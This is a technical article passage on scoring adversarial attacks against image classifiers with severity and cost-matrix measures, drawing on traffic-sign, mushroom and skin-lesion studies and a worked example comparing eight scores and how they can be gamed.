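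Benchmarks were still not using severity scores in late 2026. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench records each model's accuracy with and without AutoAttack, along with its architecture, publication details and use of extra training data. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a new benchmark for video classifiers, covers attack success, accuracy, perceptual distortion, running time and memory use. None of these measures depends on how much the new label differs in meaning from the original.

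However, the plain count also depends on arbitrary choices, above all the perturbation limit. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. A system with such a detector could be much safer than its robust accuracy suggests.

High robust accuracy does not mean that a network divides the world into classes as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. These rates had to average 50%, because each person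 had to side with one classifier or the other, so they show only that no classifier was much better than the rest. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Similar signs and similar mushrooms

The argument for task costs is that similarity doesn't measure harm. Speed limit signs for 20 and 70 would be neighbours in any sensible class tree, but a car that confuses them may kill someone.

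Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, gave every possible confusion between road signs a severity score: 0 for no safety risk, 1 for a minor effect and 10 for a possible serious accident. The risk is the average score over all images, with correct labels counted as 0, and the safety score is 1/(1 + risk). Here are the results for two networks on two collections of signs, under PGD with a limit of 0.03 (about 8/255):

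| Collection | Network | Robust accuracy | Serious errors | Minor errors | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 56.8% | 195 | 1,522 | 64.5% |
| GTSRB | EfficientNetB0 | 55.5% | 118 | 1,497 | 70.2% |
| ArTS | VGG16 | 90.2% | 26 | 238 | 91.6% |
| ArTS | EfficientNetB0 | 92.1% | 40 | 220 | 89.8% |

In both collections, the network with the higher robust accuracy has the lower safety score. The GTSRB result doesn't depend on the exact scores, because EfficientNetB0 made fewer serious errors and fewer minor ones, and exceeded the other network only in harmless errors. On ArTS, VGG16 is safer as long as a serious error counts for more than about 1.3 times as much as a minor one, and few people would dispute that it should.

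Mushrooms are an even clearer case. The poisonous panther cap looks much like the blusher, which is edible when cooked. Both belong to the genus *Amanita*, so a biological tree gives the confusion the lowest possible distance. The direction of the error also matters, but tree distance is the same both ways. Mistaking an edible mushroom for a poisonous one means at worst an empty basket, as Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024) point out in *FungiTastic*.

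A 2024 competition in recognising mushrooms, without any attacks, set the cost of taking a poisonous species for an edible one at 100 and the cost of the reverse at 1. Picek, Šulc and Matas (2024), in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, report that the team with the lowest average cost, 0.072, came only fifth by error rate. The team that came second by error rate had an average cost of 0.396, more than five times as high. (Teams could enter a different model for each measure.)

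### Cost matrices

A cost matrix $C$ lists the cost of every possible error, with $C_{jk}$ the cost of labelling an image of class $j$ as class $k$ and zeros for correct labels. If the classifier labelled all $N$ images correctly before the attack, the average cost is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_{y_i,\,\mathrm{post}_i}$$

Several of the earlier scores are special cases of this formula. Even the plain fooling rate assigns a cost to each error, always 1. QI-Wup and group-level rates set the cost to 1 for some errors and 0 for the rest, and DM uses normalised ranks from the network's similarity lists.

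Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, built cost matrices into certified robustness. For each image and each costly wrong class $k$, they compute a lower bound $J_k$ on the gap between the logits of the true class and class $k$ under any perturbation within the limit. If $J_k$ is positive, no attack within the limit can produce label $k$. The robust cost adds up the costs of all the classes that they can't rule out, averaged over the images that have at least one costly error:

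$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} C_{y_i k}\,\mathbb{1}[J_k(x_i) < 0]$$

The training method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss that depends on $\log\big(1 + \sum_k C_{yk}\,e^{-J_k}\big)$. If only one class is costly and its $J_k$ is −1, this term is 3.34 for a cost of 10 and 1.31 for a cost of 1. A class with a cost of 0 adds nothing, so the penalty does not train the network to defend against it.

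The next table shows the share of relevant test images for which a costly change could not be ruled out. The perturbation limit was 0.2 of the pixel range for the handwritten digits in MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Costly change | Ordinary robust training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 to 9 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| MNIST, 8 to any other digit | 22.3% | 5.8% |
| MNIST, any even digit to any other digit | 13.1% | 9.4% |
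| CIFAR-10, cat to plane | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, dog to any other class | 57.2% | 28.9% |

The gain is generally larger when fewer changes are costly. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same or improved. Zhang and Evans also imagined a cheque forger who profits from turning small digits into larger ones. They set the cost to the squared difference between the digits, so turning 1 into 9 costs 64 and turning 8 into 9 costs 1. Their training lowered the robust cost from 2.25 to 0.95.

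Robust cost adds up the costs of all the wrong classes an attacker might reach, although the image can receive only one wrong label. The total can therefore exceed the worst an attacker could do. An image that an attacker might push to either of two classes, each with a cost of 5, scores 10. An image with a single possible error of cost 9 scores only 9, even though its worst case is more serious.

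### Larger networks and medical images

Zhang and Evans's method works only for small networks. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to larger ones by replacing the runner-up's probability in the formula for the certified radius with that of the most likely costly class. In the example above, if the runner-up is harmless and the most likely costly class has a probability of 0.01, the radius grows from 0.47 to 0.79. At a limit of 0.5, the image fails the plain certificate but passes the cost-sensitive one. Guarantees can therefore be proved for cost-sensitive measures as well as for the plain count.

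On CIFAR-10, with one costly change, Xin and colleagues certified 93.5% of the relevant images at an overall accuracy of 80.9%. Zhang and Evans's method certified 92.4%, but its overall accuracy was only 61.2%.

They also tested eight training methods on photographs of skin lesions, with a cost of 10 for calling a malignant lesion benign and 1 for the reverse. Accuracy ranged only from 80.5% to 83.2%, but the share of malignant lesions recognised ranged from 0.8% to 41.3%. The new method scored highest on both measures, and it certified 34.4% of the cost-sensitive images, compared with 21.1% for the best method that ignored costs. It still missed more than half of the malignant lesions when there was no attack.

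Some recent training methods single out pairs of classes for reasons other than how harmful a mix-up would be. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) penalises the confusions that attacks cause most often, so it could penalise a common harmless error more heavily than a rare fatal one.

### Attacks that aim at cost

An attacker can also use the cost matrix. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, picked 100 ImageNet classes at random as "sensitive". Labelling a sensitive class as an ordinary one cost 200, the reverse cost 5, and errors within either set cost 1 or 2. Their attack pushes the network's probabilities towards a point where every label has a high expected cost.

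Against a network trained to resist attacks, PGD with random targets lowered accuracy to 57.0%, with an average task cost of 8.44. The cost-based attack left accuracy higher, at 60.1%, but raised the average task cost to 13.94, so robust accuracy ranks the more harmful attack as weaker.

The defender can respond by choosing the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one. With these costs and one sensitive and one ordinary class, this rule chooses the sensitive label whenever its probability exceeds 5/205, or 2.4%. Under the same cost-based attack, the rule cut the average cost from 13.94 to 3.50 but lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 49.2%.

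All of this depends on having the right costs. Hartnett and colleagues ask whether missing a malignant tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and they chose their own values mostly arbitrarily. Even careful matrices contain doubtful entries. Gao and colleagues assign no safety risk to misreading a stop sign as "go right" in GTSRB, but a minor risk to misreading one as "front or right" in ArTS. ImageNet has no task of its own, so any cost matrix for it would be invented.

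### Six photographs, eight scores

Here is an invented example for comparing the scores. A car's classifier has 12 classes in a tree with two branches. The artefacts branch contains three signs and three vehicles, and the living things branch contains three people and three dogs. Labels in the same group of three are at distance 1, labels in different groups of the same branch are at distance 2, and labels in different branches are at distance 3. With the root at depth 1, the Wu-Palmer similarities are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, respectively.

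The car brakes for stop signs and for any vehicle, person or animal in its path. An error costs 10 if the car drives too fast or fails to stop, 1 if it brakes needlessly, and 0 if its response is still right. Two attacks alter the same six photographs, all of which the classifier labelled correctly. Attack A changes all six labels and attack B changes two:

| Attack | Change of label | Old label's new rank | Tree distance | Place in the network's list | Cost |
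|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | speed limit 20 to speed limit 70 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| A | Norfolk terrier to Norwich terrier | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | truck to stop sign | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A | bus to stop sign | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A | child to beagle | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| A | adult to Norwich terrier | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | speed limit 20 to child | 9 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| B | Norfolk terrier to truck | 7 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

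The scores are:

| Score | Attack A | Attack B | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | 100% | 33% | A |
| FR@5 | 0% | 33% | B |
| QI-Wup, threshold 0.7 | 67% | 33% | A |
| Group-level rate, artefacts and living things | 0% | 33% | B |
| Average Mistake | 1.67 | 3.00 | B |
| Average tree distance over all images | 1.67 | 1.00 | A |
| DM | 0.18 | 0.32 | B |
| Total cost | 10 | 1 | A |

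The first reversal, between the fooling rate and FR@5, comes from the cut-off $K$. Attack A leaves every old label in second or third place. A leads at $K = 1$, the attacks tie at $K = 2$, and B leads from $K = 3$ to $K = 8$.

QI-Wup and the group-level rate use the same tree and differ only in how distant an error must be to count. With a threshold of 0.7, QI-Wup counts errors at distances of 2 and 3, including four of attack A's. The group-level rate counts only errors at a distance of 3, which cross between artefacts and living things. Lowering the QI-Wup threshold to 0.5 would give the same result as the group-level rate.

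The next reversal comes from the denominator. Attack B's errors have a total distance of 6, which averages 3.00 over its two errors and 1.00 over all six photographs.

DM also divides by all six photographs, but it scores B higher because it takes similarity from the network's weights. If the ranks came from the tree instead, with tied classes sharing their average rank, A would score 0.29 and B 0.26. The invented network's weights put stop signs close to trucks and buses, as a real network's might if its training images often showed them in the same street scenes.

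A again ranks ahead of B on task cost, for a reason that would not show up in any similarity source. Nearly all the harm comes from one error between neighbouring speed limits, and B's two distant errors hardly affect what the car does.

### Better scores without a change in risk

An attacker can raise Average Mistake by leaving some photographs unaltered. If attack A left the speed limit sign and the terrier unaltered, its Average Mistake would rise from 1.67 to 2.00, while its total cost would fall from 10 to 0. An attacker can also raise FR@5 by continuing after the top label has changed, although the car acts only on that label. QI-Wup, group-level rates and DM all give an attack a better score for changing a terrier's label to "truck" than to "Norwich terrier", even where the car would brake in either case.

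A defender can manipulate QI-Vis and DM without changing any predictions. Adding the same vector $v$ to every class weight vector raises all the logits by the same amount, $v \cdot h$, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, but the cosine similarities change. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but after adding (3, 3) they become (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96. A large enough $v$ pushes every pair above the QI-Vis threshold of 0.1, and QI-Vis is then 0 under any attack. DM can also change if the addition reorders the similarity lists. Testers could prevent this by subtracting the average weight vector from every class weight vector before computing similarities.

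The fooling rate also has weaknesses. A network that labels every image "truck" can't be fooled, but its robust accuracy would be only about 0.1% on ImageNet. A defence can also raise robust accuracy by making the usual attacks fail, even though better attacks could still find adversarial examples. RobustBench tries to address this second weakness, and a certificate removes it for perturbations within the certificate's limit.

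Cost scores can be manipulated through the cost matrix. With the mushroom costs, a program that called every specimen poisonous would have an average cost of at most 1, lower than the 1.604 that one team averaged in the 2024 competition. The program would prevent poisonings but never identify an edible mushroom, so a cost score needs an accuracy figure beside it. A defender who sets the costs can also assign low ones to the network's most common errors. Publishing the number of errors at each severity level, as Gao and colleagues did, lets readers apply their own costs.
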